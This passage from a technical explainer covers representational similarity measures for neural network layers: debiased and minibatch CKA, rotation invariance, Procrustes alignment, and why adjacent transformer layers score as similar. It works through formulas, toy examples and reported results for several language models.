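The bias comes from the diagonals, so the correction starts by setting them to zero. Le Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues later used it to correct CKA. Murphy and colleagues give the steps:

1. Set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero.
2. From every off-diagonal entry, subtract its row sum and its column sum, each divided by n − 2, and add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2).
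3. Leave the diagonal at zero and compute the cosine between the two resulting matrices.

The second step replaces ordinary centering, which would put nonzero values back on the diagonal. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and a slightly negative score means the layers are no more alike than expected by chance. The result can be very inaccurate with very few inputs. For the four inputs of the running example, it is exactly 1, compared with 0.82 for ordinary CKA.

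In the brain comparison, debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled and random data and small but positive for correctly paired scans. For the paired scans, it also recovered the known pattern that early visual areas resemble the lower layers of image networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) ran a similar check with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions. Debiased CKA between shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054, whereas the Gaussian formula for ordinary CKA gives 0.04 to 0.08.

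The correction can reverse the direction of an effect. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) added random noise to language models' averaged token vectors. Ordinary CKA rose, although the noise carried no information, because noise spreads variance over more directions and so raises the chance level. Debiased CKA did not show this increase.

Debiasing corrects for a limited number of inputs but not for unrecorded dimensions. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the debiased score can be far too low when researchers record only some of the neurons, even if the full populations match perfectly. This is a serious problem in neuroscience, but it doesn't arise in a transformer if the researcher records every dimension of the residual stream.

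### Computing CKA in small batches

The direct method of computing CKA holds the activations for the whole dataset in memory at once, so a large comparison can require more memory than is available. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) introduced minibatch CKA to avoid this. Minibatch CKA splits the inputs into batches and computes unbiased estimates of the three HSIC terms for each batch. It averages each term over all batches, then divides to get CKA. As the number of batches grows, the result converges to the value for the full dataset.

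Averaging HSIC over batches works only with the unbiased estimator. The ordinary estimator is biased in each batch, and averaging over more batches doesn't reduce that bias. For 4,096-dimensional Gaussian data in batches of 256, it would give unrelated layers a CKA of about 0.94.

*Objectives Matter* (2023) used CKA to compare image transformers on 1,024 images, in batches of only 32. Using batches of up to 1,024 images and totals of up to a million made no noticeable difference to the results.

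### How many inputs are enough

The chance level usually determines how many inputs ordinary CKA needs. Keeping it below 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per effective dimension. In the worst case, where all 4,096 dimensions have equal variance, that is about 78,000 inputs, nearly as many as CCA needs. When a few directions hold most of the variance, the number of inputs needed is far lower for CKA but not for CCA.

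Debiased CKA has no such chance level, so the number of inputs needed depends on how much random error the researcher can accept. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million, and *Objectives Matter* got stable results from 1,024. These results suggest that a few thousand varied inputs are often enough for a debiased score, though both come from image models. Gahtan and colleagues tested sixteen language models on 10,000 passages and found that debiasing hardly changed how average similarity fell with the distance between layers.

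These numbers assume independent inputs. Tokens from the same passage share a topic and much of their context, so 10,000 tokens from 20 documents provide less evidence than 10,000 tokens each from a different document. Shuffled controls have the same problem, and Gröger and colleagues note that shuffles of grouped inputs must preserve the grouping.

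## Which changes between layers each measure can detect

Using enough inputs deals with chance similarity, but no sample size removes the limits that follow from how the measures are defined. For example, if a layer rotates every input's vector in the same way, CKA and SVCCA both give a perfect score.

### Why rotation leaves the scores unchanged

Let X be one layer's centered activation matrix, with one input per row, and let Q be a rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. If the other layer's matrix is XQ, its Gram matrix is

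(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

The two Gram matrices are identical, so CKA equals 1.

For SVCCA, write X = PSWᵀ, its singular value decomposition. P holds the inputs' positions along each principal component, scaled to length 1, S holds the components' sizes, and W holds their directions. Then

XQ = PS(QᵀW)ᵀ.

Suppose two layers differ only in the directions of their components in neuron space. SVCCA uses the singular values to decide how many components to keep, and it computes the correlations from the components' values across inputs. Both are the same in the two layers, so SVCCA keeps the same components and finds that they all correlate perfectly.

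Rotating a layer also leaves its similarity to any third layer unchanged. Rotating each layer of a 32-layer model by a different random orthogonal matrix Q would therefore produce exactly the same heatmap.

If two layers of equal width have a CKA of exactly 1, they can differ only by a rotation, a uniform rescaling and a constant offset. If their CCA score is 1 and there are enough inputs, they can differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant offset.

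### Three changes to four inputs

Suppose a layer places four inputs at A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 2) and D = (0, −2). The vertical axis has 80 percent of the variance. SVCCA would keep both axes at its usual threshold, so it gives the same scores as CCA here. Consider three things the next layer might do:

- It turns the cloud by 90 degrees, which moves A to (0, 1), B to (0, −1), C to (−2, 0) and D to (2, 0).
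- It doubles the horizontal axis, which moves A to (2, 0) and B to (−2, 0).
- It replaces the horizontal coordinates with (1, 1, −1, −1)/√2, which have the same variance but no correlation with either original column.

| Change | Sample-wise cosine | CKA | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal axis doubled | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Horizontal axis replaced | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

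The sample-wise cosine is the only one of the three measures that changes under the quarter turn. It does not change under the doubling, because A and B move farther from the origin without changing direction.

CKA falls further for the doubling than for the replacement, although a later layer could undo only the doubling. After the replacement, A and B are both at (0.71, 0), so no later layer can use these vectors to distinguish them. CKA is still 0.94 because the replacement leaves the vertical axis, which has most of the variance, intact.

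CCA ignores the doubling and falls to 0.5 for the replacement, because one of the two dimensions no longer matches.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a general rule for how much CKA falls when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component. The drop is roughly that component's squared variance divided by the sum of all the squared variances. In the example, this is 4/68, or 6 percent, for an axis with 20 percent of the variance. Recordings from monkeys' brains in five experiments fitted the rule well. The researchers also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA with the recordings. For one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while a decoder still recovered less about the monkeys' task from the adjusted noise than from the recordings.

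### When only some directions turn

A layer can rotate only part of the representation. Interpretability researchers often describe a residual stream vector as a sum of features, each with its own direction. If X = AF, where each row of A lists how strongly one input has each feature and the rows of F are the feature directions, then the Gram matrix XXᵀ is A(FFᵀ)Aᵀ. Since FFᵀ contains only the inner products between feature directions, the only properties of those directions that affect CKA are their lengths and the angles between them.

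One feature can therefore move while the others stay in place, and CKA will still be 1. If the example had an unused third dimension, a layer could move the horizontal feature onto it, so that A goes to (0, 0, 1) and B to (0, 0, −1). The moved feature would still be at right angles to the vertical one, and the Gram matrix would be the same, but the sample-wise cosine would be 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions, many of them nearly empty, has many directions a feature could move to in this way.

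CKA does fall if the angles change. Suppose the horizontal feature tilts toward the vertical one by an angle θ. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of the two features, and the features are uncorrelated across inputs, then

CKA = 1 / √(1 + 2 sin²θ × λ₁λ₂ / (λ₁² + λ₂²)).

In the example, where the variances are in a 1 to 4 ratio, a tilt of 30 degrees gives a CKA of 0.95. If the tilting feature had a hundredth of the other's variance, the same tilt would give 0.9975. For small features, the drop in CKA from 1 is nearly proportional to the variance of the feature that tilts. With more features, the sum in the denominator includes all their squared variances, so a tilt between two small features has almost no effect on CKA. CCA stays at 1 for any tilt short of 90 degrees, because a linear map can still separate the two features.

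### Fitting the rotation directly

To find out whether a layer has rotated its inputs, a researcher can fit a rotation. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the R that brings XR as close as possible to the second layer's matrix Y:

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes that trace as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. The trace then equals the sum of the singular values in Σ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of VᵀRᵀU. This product is itself a rotation matrix, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when all the diagonal entries equal 1, which happens when

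R = UVᵀ.

The distance that remains after this fit is the Procrustes distance. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) made it part of a family of shape metrics in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. They center both matrices, then minimize either the distance ‖X − YQ‖ or the angle between X and YQ over all rotations Q. Only the distance depends on the overall scale of the activations.

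Both versions obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two layers is never more than the distance by way of a third. One minus a cosine can break this rule. If two successive steps each have a cosine of 0.99, each counts as a change of 0.01, but together they can amount to 0.04. Williams and colleagues found that one minus the Procrustes cosine broke the rule for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10 percent of 100,000 pairs of image networks. Using the angle as the distance, instead of one minus its cosine, avoids these violations.

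The family also connects Procrustes with CCA. Fully whitening both layers first makes the cosine of the angle after the best rotation equal to the mean canonical correlation, and partial whitening gives measures in between. A stricter version aligns layers only by reordering their neurons, so a general rotation changes its result. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends that version to layers with different numbers of neurons.

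Procrustes and CKA both use the singular values of XᵀY, but CKA adds up their squares and Procrustes adds up the values themselves, so smaller components have more influence on the Procrustes score. When the horizontal axis of the example is replaced, the Procrustes cosine is 0.80, which matches the 20 percent of variance lost. Cloos and colleagues tried to make angular Procrustes and CKA scores diverge on one set of recordings, and found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but CKA could be high when the Procrustes score was much lower.

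For the quarter turn, however, the Procrustes distance is 0. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes it as the distance left after rotations and reflections have been "removed". What was removed is R, so a researcher who wants to know about rotation has to look at R and compare it with the identity matrix I. For a residual stream with d dimensions,

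‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R).

This is 0 if the best fit involves no rotation and about √(2d) for a random rotation. In the example, it is 2 for the quarter turn and 0 for the doubling.

R can only be interpreted together with the quality of the fit. When the horizontal axis is replaced, one singular value of XᵀY is 0, and the fit is equally good whether R keeps that axis or flips it, so ‖R − I‖ can be 0 or 2 for the same data. Between two layers of unrelated random numbers, R is a random rotation even though neither layer is a rotation of the other.

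The aligned cosine, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists among the alignment measures, can check whether rotation explains a change between layers. It applies the fitted rotation R to the first layer and then computes the sample-wise cosine. For the quarter turn, the cosine rises from 0 to 1. For the replacement, it stays at 0.47, so rotation explains none of that change. The researcher should compute the aligned cosine on inputs not used to fit R, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters and can fit noise.

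### Separately trained models

Kornblith and colleagues had a good reason to ignore rotation when they compared separately trained networks. If the distribution of the random starting weights favours no direction, applying a fixed rotation to the activations throughout training does not change how training is likely to proceed. Nothing therefore leads two training runs to the same coordinates.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders transfer between nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. At every internal layer from the third onward, an autoencoder trained on one copy did worse on the others' activations than predicting their mean. After a single Procrustes rotation for each pair of copies and each layer,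 the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

The average ‖R − I‖ was 31.99, compared with 32.00 expected for a random rotation. McCann concludes that the copies compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The 31.99 is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated activations would give the same number, but the autoencoder's recovery is hard to explain unless the copies have similar geometry. The match is incomplete, though, since McCann also compared how strongly individual autoencoder features responded to the same text in two copies, and the average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

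Coordinates can also drift within a single training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one copy, McCann measured a ‖R − I‖ of 16.81 at layer 3, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between the original and rotated axes. Because the formula takes a square root, the norm is about half that of a random rotation even with a cosine this high. Ignoring rotation is also reasonable when comparing checkpoints, if the question is whether the model has kept the same geometry.

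### Two layers of one model

Within a trained model, the layers share one set of coordinates. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved Elhage and colleagues' observation that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the model's output unchanged. Normalization by length doesn't interfere, because rotation preserves length. But according to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the separate scaling factors that normalization applies to each dimension must first be merged into the neighbouring weights, as must the mean subtraction that some models use.

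Ashkboos and colleagues used a different rotation at each layer so that they could shrink the model by deleting its smallest principal components. This required an extra matrix on the residual connection between layers to convert one layer's coordinates into the next layer's. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so any rotation of its residual stream between two layers must come from the updates, which must be large. Rotating a vector by 10 degrees takes an update 0.17 times as long as the vector, and rotating it by 90 degrees takes one 1.41 times as long.

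The layers needed different rotations because their signals were "not aligned", but this doesn't show that the residual stream itself rotates. The rotations aligned principal components, which can swap order when only the variances change. If a layer tripled the horizontal axis of the example, the first principal component would change from vertical to horizontal even though no input had changed direction.

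A rotation between layers matters because later weights depend on fixed directions. Suppose a neuron in a later layer takes the horizontal coordinate as its input. Before the quarter turn, its input is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C and D. Afterwards, its input is 0 for A and B, −2 for C and 2 for D. The neuron now distinguishes C from D instead of A from B, even though CKA and CCA between the original and rotated representations are both 1.

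Ignoring rotation can still be reasonable when comparing layers. Each layer has its own weights, which training fitted to the coordinates at that depth, so a layer can read rotated vectors if the rotation was present during training. Rotation also makes no difference to someone who trains a new classifier at each layer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, with suitable normalization, the Procrustes distance, which ignores rotation, limits how much two layers can differ on average in what linear decoders extract from them.

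Rotating a layer's activations does make a difference when the weights of the later layers stay fixed. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the activations from one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B by increasing amounts. The squared difference from the original activations grew to about 700,000, while CKA stayed at 1. Han considers the squared difference misleading because the next layer's weights could be rotated to compensate, but this argument applies only if someone changes those weights.

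In another experiment, Han restored a corrupted language model's internal states until each layer's CKA with the original was about 0.99. The model still predicted text very badly, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 100 to 10,000 times the original's. Training it to match the original's output probabilities brought perplexity to within 1 percent of the original's, although the internal states were no better aligned. Rotation may not fully explain the poor predictions, because a CKA of 0.99 also leaves room for errors in small components.

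The sample-wise cosine or the fitted R is more relevant than CKA for deciding whether to remove a layer, because the next layer would receive the vectors without any rotation the removed layer had applied.

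## Why adjacent layers score as highly similar

The residual stream leaving layer 31 of a transformer is the stream that left layer 30 plus layer 31's update. The two states would therefore resemble each other even if layer 31 computed something entirely new. To interpret a high similarity score between adjacent layers, a researcher first needs to know how high the score would be from this overlap alone.

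### What accumulation alone produces

Gahtan and colleagues calculate this for an idealized stream that starts at zero, so that the state after layer l is the sum of the first l updates. They assume that every update has the same covariance matrix Σ across inputs and that updates from different layers are uncorrelated. Take two layers i and j, with i below j:

1. The covariances of uncorrelated updates add up, so the state at layer i has covariance iΣ and the state at layer j has covariance jΣ.
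2. The two states have exactly the first i updates in common, so their cross-covariance is also iΣ.
3. The covariance form of linear CKA then gives

CKA = ‖iΣ‖² / (‖iΣ‖ × ‖jΣ‖) = i/j.

In a 32-layer model where no layer repeats anything that another layer wrote, CKA is 0.97 between layers 30 and 31 and 0.25 between layers 8 and 32. It averages 0.90 over the 31 adjacent pairs. The same average is 0.71 for a six-layer model and 0.94 for a 64-layer one, so adjacent layers are more similar in deeper models for purely arithmetical reasons.

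CCA, SVCCA and cosine similarity show the same effect. Every canonical correlation between the two states equals √(i/j), so the mean CCA correlation is 0.98 for layers 30 and 31 and 0.5 for layers 8 and 32. SVCCA gives the same values because both states have the same principal components in the same proportions, so truncation removes the same directions from each. The sample-wise cosine similarity is also about √(i/j) in a wide residual stream.

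Gahtan and colleagues checked the result on artificial data with 32 layers, 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 inputs. When the starting state was small, neighbouring layers had an average CKA of 0.911. This exceeds the predicted 0.90 by the amount that chance similarity would add at this sample size. A large starting state raises the scores further because all layers share it. If its covariance is c times that of one update, CKA becomes (c + i)/(c + j). When updates were a tenth as long as the starting state, making c equal to 100, the simulated average was 0.992.

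Real updates differ in size, but assuming they are equal is reasonable for an untrained model. Csordás and colleagues point out that every sublayer receives normalized input, so all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected length at the start of training. Because the residual stream keeps growing, later updates change its direction less. Training could offset this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most models are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

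Csordás and colleagues measured the length of layer updates relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school mathematics problems. This relative length stayed about constant through the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Where it is constant, the scores of neighbouring layers no longer rise toward 1 with depth. For example, if unrelated updates lengthen the stream by 5 percent per layer, neighbouring layers have a CKA of 1/1.05², or 0.91, at every depth.

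The effect of the addition also appears within a single layer. *Exploring Transformer Placement in Variational Autoencoders for Tabular Data Generation* (2026) compared the input of small transformer blocks with each intermediate result. Similarity was lower after normalization and attention, then rose sharply once the block added its input back.

However, a residual connection doesn't guarantee a high score. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) measured linear CKA in a masked diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens over several steps. CKA was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and nearly 1 between adjacent layers after that. The drop occurred between the same two layers at all five stages of generation tested. An unrelated update spread over the same directions as the residual stream would have to be 2.3 times as long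 as the stream to cause this drop. A shorter update could cause it if its variance were concentrated in a few directions.

### Effective depth and its reference value

The effective depth that Gahtan and colleagues use to summarize a similarity matrix depends on ρ(k), the average CKA between layers that are k apart. For a model with L layers,

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. The weights look arbitrary but have a simple meaning. There are L − k pairs of layers at distance k, so (1 − k/L) ρ(k) is the sum of their scores divided by L. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, and the 1 accounts for the diagonal. The denominator is therefore the sum of all L² cells divided by L, and D is 1 divided by the average cell. An effective depth of 1.25 means that the matrix averages 0.8.

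For the idealized stream, the scores i/j above the diagonal add up to L(L − 1)/4. Counting both halves and the diagonal, the matrix sums to L(L + 1)/2, so

D = 2L / (L + 1).

A stack of L layers with completely unrelated updates has an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 however deep the model. Its similarity matrix averages slightly more than one half. An effective depth of 1.9 therefore does not mean that only two layers do anything. Gahtan and colleagues warn against this reading and treat 2L/(L + 1) as a reference for maximally diverse updates.

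*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) also uses the term "effective depth", but for the layer at which a model switches from building features to refining its prediction. By one of its definitions, the switch comes where the cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream turns from negative to positive. For Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, this gives an effective depth between 43 and 46, depending on the task. Qwen3.5-27B also has 64 layers, and its effective depth by the CKA formula is 1.34. The first figure is a position in the network and the second is an average similarity, so they don't conflict.

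### Results for sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues applied the formula to sixteen models, using states averaged over each of 10,000 passages. The table groups the results by model family. The gap is the percentage by which the effective depth falls below 2L/(L + 1), so a positive gap means layers are more alike than accumulation alone would make them.

| Models | Layers | Average CKA of neighbours | Effective depth | Gap (%) |
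|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B (five models) | 6–24 | 0.86–0.95 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28 |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B (three models) | 16–40 | 0.97–0.99 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B (five models) | 24–64 | 0.97–0.99 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.97 | 1.54 | 21 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0.91 | 2.30 | −18 |

Fifteen of the sixteen models have a positive gap, and their neighbouring layers are also more similar than the i/j rule predicts for their depth. Accumulation would give the 32-layer OLMo-2-7B an average similarity of 0.90 between neighbouring layers, but the measured average is 0.988. Resampling the passages changed the effective depth by less than 1 percent in the five models that Gahtan and colleagues tested.

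Gemma-3-12B is the exception, but its result depends on a few large activations and directions. When Gahtan and colleagues reduced the influence of those activations and directions, the model's gap became positive, as it was for the other models.

High similarity between neighbouring layers doesn't imply high similarity between layers further apart. Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B both have 32 layers, and the average similarity between neighbouring layers is 0.973 in Mistral and 0.974 in Qwen. The average over the whole matrix is 0.65 for Mistral and 0.87 for Qwen, so distant layers are much less alike in Mistral than in Qwen. Small changes can add up over many layers or partly reverse one another, and comparing only neighbouring layers doesn't show which has happened.

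Gahtan and colleagues often divide effective depth by the number of layers. Because effective depth stays between 1 and about 2 in nearly all models, this ratio mostly reflects the number of layers. Among the Qwen3.5 models, a lower ratio goes with better scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.90). But the larger models in this family also tend to have more layers, so the correlation is not evidence that similar layers make a model more capable.

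### Where the extra similarity comes from

The reference value assumes updates of equal size, no starting state and no correlation between updates. Gahtan and colleagues replaced these assumptions with measurements from each model, one after another, and recalculated the reference each time:

| Reference keeps | Gap for Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gap for OLMo-2-7B (%) | Range over all sixteen models (%) |
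|---|---|---|---|
| Measured sizes of updates | 41 | 69 | 17 to 77 |
| Sizes and starting state | 41 | 68 | 17 to 77 |
| Sizes, starting state and similarity of updates | −40 | −7 | −89 to −3 |

Using the real update sizes made the gap larger in every model except Mistral-7B. This would be expected if later updates tend to be larger, since large late updates make the final states less like the early ones. Adding the starting state changed little. The gap closed only when the reference included the measured similarity between updates, and it then turned negative in all sixteen models. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that correlated updates account for most of the extra similarity.

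They also measured the updates directly, and in the six models for which they report results, neighbouring updates had an average CKA between 0.60 and 0.85. The effective-depth formula gives values between 1.3 and 2.1 for the updates. If the updates were unrelated, it would give a value close to the number of layers, given enough inputs.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer's update is on average 0.37 times as long as the residual stream after the update is added. If updates were unrelated to the stream and spread over the same directions, a rough calculation gives neighbouring layers a CKA of about 1 − 0.37², or 0.86. The measured average is 0.96, so the updates must largely preserve the existing pattern of similarities between inputs. The calculation uses the average ratio for every layer, and accounting for variation between layers would lower the predicted CKA further.

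The negative gaps in the last row of the table mean that when updates are similar, the accumulated states are less similar than the third reference predicts. This is probably because the reference describes each state with a single number and assumes that similar updates reinforce one another. CKA ignores rotation, so it is 1 even between updates that are rotated copies of each other, which reinforce each other only partly, or exact opposites, which cancel.

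Some updates partly cancel what is already in the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each update and the residual stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative through the rest of the first half, where layers tend to erase part of the stream's contents. It turned positive around the middle, so later layers tend to strengthen those contents. Csordás and colleagues note that the cosine may not reveal a new feature if the same layer also erases another.

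### Why untrained networks also score high

Correlated updates could mean that layers learned to do similar things. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, and its layers also score high. Gahtan and colleagues compared trained models with untrained copies of the same architectures. Taking 1 divided by each effective depth gives the average of the whole similarity matrix:

| Model | Layers | Average CKA, trained | Average CKA, random weights |
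|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

In all nine untrained networks, the average similarity is well above the value of about 0.5 that unrelated updates would give. The i/j rule underestimates this similarity because a layer computes its update from the stream. If a layer applies a random linear map to the stream, the map roughly preserves the angles between inputs, especially if most of the variance lies in a few directions. The update then arranges the inputs much as the stream does, and so does the sum of the two. CKA stays near 1 even though the update points in a new direction. If the update is as long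 as the stream, the cosine between a sample's vectors before and after the layer falls to 0.71.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect between separate image networks. Images with similar raw pixels tend to stay similar in the early layers of any network. The researchers made two noisy copies of an image classifier by separately adding strong random noise to its weights, so the copies shared no useful computation. On 20 images, the CKA between the copies' first layers was 0.99, while the first layers of the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar images scored only 0.95. Chance similarity probably inflated both scores because the sample was so small.

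To correct for this, Cui and colleagues fit the Gram matrix of the raw inputs to each layer's Gram matrix and subtract the fitted part before computing CKA. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72. The correction helped mainly in early layers. Corrected CKA separated every pair of trained networks from the random pairs in the fourth of eight blocks, whereas ordinary CKA separated at most 28 percent. Both versions failed almost completely from the fifth block on.

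The effect of training on similarity looks small or large depending on the measure. Gahtan and colleagues report that the effective depth divided by the number of layers differs by at most 0.018 between trained and untrained models, and conclude that architecture and initialization largely set its scale. However, in Qwen3.5-2B that difference of 0.018 corresponds to a rise in average CKA from 0.66 to 0.93. In Llama-3.1-8B, training lowered the average from 0.90 to 0.68. These changes are large compared with the variation between random starting weights, which Gahtan and colleagues found to be tiny in the seven architectures they tested with five sets of weights each. Architecture explains why the scores are high, but training can raise or lower them substantially.

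Further training of a finished model seems to matter much less. Gahtan and colleagues compared three models with their instruction-tuned versions and found almost no difference in effective depth.

### Weakening the residual connection

If the residual connection causes the similarity, weakening it should lower the scores. Gahtan and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer nanoGPT, a small language model, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. They multiplied the residual stream by a factor γ before adding each sublayer's output, so γ = 1 gives an ordinary transformer. The table shows averages after 5,000 training steps.

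| Factor γ | Average CKA of neighbours | Effective depth | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 3.35 |

With γ at 0.5 or below, layers became less alike, but the models failed to learn. Their loss was 3.35, which a model can reach from character frequencies alone. The ordinary model also had a poor final loss, but this was because it overfitted its small training text after reaching 1.56 at 1,500 steps. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the residual connection contributes causally to the similarity and that avoiding this similarity can conflict with stable training. They limit both claims to this small model, for which they ran only two or three random seeds per setting.

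The result at 0.75 shows that directly carried content is only one source of similarity between adjacent layers. Each layer has two sublayers, so it multiplies the incoming stream by 0.75² = 0.56. By the twelfth layer, the directly carried part of the first layer's state has shrunk to about 0.2 percent of its original size. If the updates were unrelated, the CKA of adjacent layers would settle at 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The measured value was 0.95, almost the same as in the ordinary model, so the updates must have rebuilt much of the similarity that the weaker connection no longer carried. Layers that compute their updates from the same stream can therefore stay similar even when less content is carried directly.

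Weak residual connections don't always prevent learning. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) weakened the connections gradually with depth, leaving them almost complete in early layers. This kept their benefits for training while encouraging more abstract features in deep layers. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) weakened the connection at one layer at a time in a 12-layer model. Doing so at the first layer consistently improved validation performance, though removing a connection completely made training worse. The failures in nanoGPT may therefore come from weakening every connection strongly and equally.

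### The linearity score

An influential earlier result used neither CKA nor SVCCA. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a linear map predicts one layer's states from the previous layer's. They center both activation matrices and scale each to a norm of 1, which gives X and Y, and then compute

linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²,

where the minimum is over all d × d matrices A. The score is the share of the second layer's variance that a linear regression on the first layer explains. In GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other text-generating transformers, it was close to 1 between successive layers, and the paper's abstract gives 0.99.

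Layers can score this high without being nearly linear. Y contains the old stream plus an update, and a linear map can always reproduce the old stream, so any error comes from the update. If the update is a tenth as long as the stream and completely unpredictable, the score is still 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that updates were short relative to the stream, and that the score fell considerably when they subtracted the previous layer's states and tried to predict only the update. They also found that a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest in some layers of OPT-1.3B, so a high average can hide strongly nonlinear behaviour on particular tokens.

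The abstract calls the result a Procrustes similarity, and later papers, including the one by Gahtan and colleagues, cite it under that name, but the formula is different. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation, whereas the matrix A can also stretch, shear or discard directions. The linearity score is at least as high as the corresponding Procrustes score and can be much higher, so a value of 0.99 doesn't show that successive layers differ by little more than a rotation.

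A high linearity score doesn't rule out a rotation. A layer that rotated every vector by 90 degrees would score exactly 1, because a rotation is a linear map. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the states of adjacent layers were closely aligned by cosine similarity, which is separate evidence against large rotations.

Cosine similarity between layers can also rise while linearity falls. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the cosine between successive layers toward 1. These models' updates had lower linearity scores than those of models trained without the penalty. The researchers hypothesize that the layers compensated by doing more nonlinear processing.

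### How similarity changes during training

Comparing a trained model with a randomly initialized one shows only the net effect of training. Several researchers have measured the similarity between layers at successive checkpoints.

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, trained ViT-Small/16, a 12-layer image transformer, for 100 epochs on photographs from 100 classes. They recorded the CLS token, an extra token whose final vector the classifier uses, for 1,000 validation images. Average CKA and SVCCA across pairs of layers fell quickly early in training, then levelled off. After training, neighbouring layers were still highly similar, with the lowest scores between layers 4 and 5.

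The small number of images probably doesn't explain the decline. Kapil and Upla found in earlier work that this kind of model spreads its variance over more directions as it trains. That raises the chance level of CKA, and of SVCCA too if more components pass its threshold, so the true decline may be larger than the measured one.

Gahtan and colleagues found two different patterns in language models. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap to the reference fell steadily from about 44 percent after 2 billion tokens of training to 26 percent after 300 billion. The average CKA over all pairs of layers therefore fell from about 0.93 to 0.70. The three OLMo-2 models changed very little:

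- The 1B model had a gap of about 40 percent at its first checkpoint after initialization, at 21 billion tokens, and stayed near that value.
- The 7B model stayed between 40 and 41 percent from 412 billion to 3.5 trillion tokens.
- The 13B model stayed between 40 and 43 percent from initialization to 5 trillion tokens.

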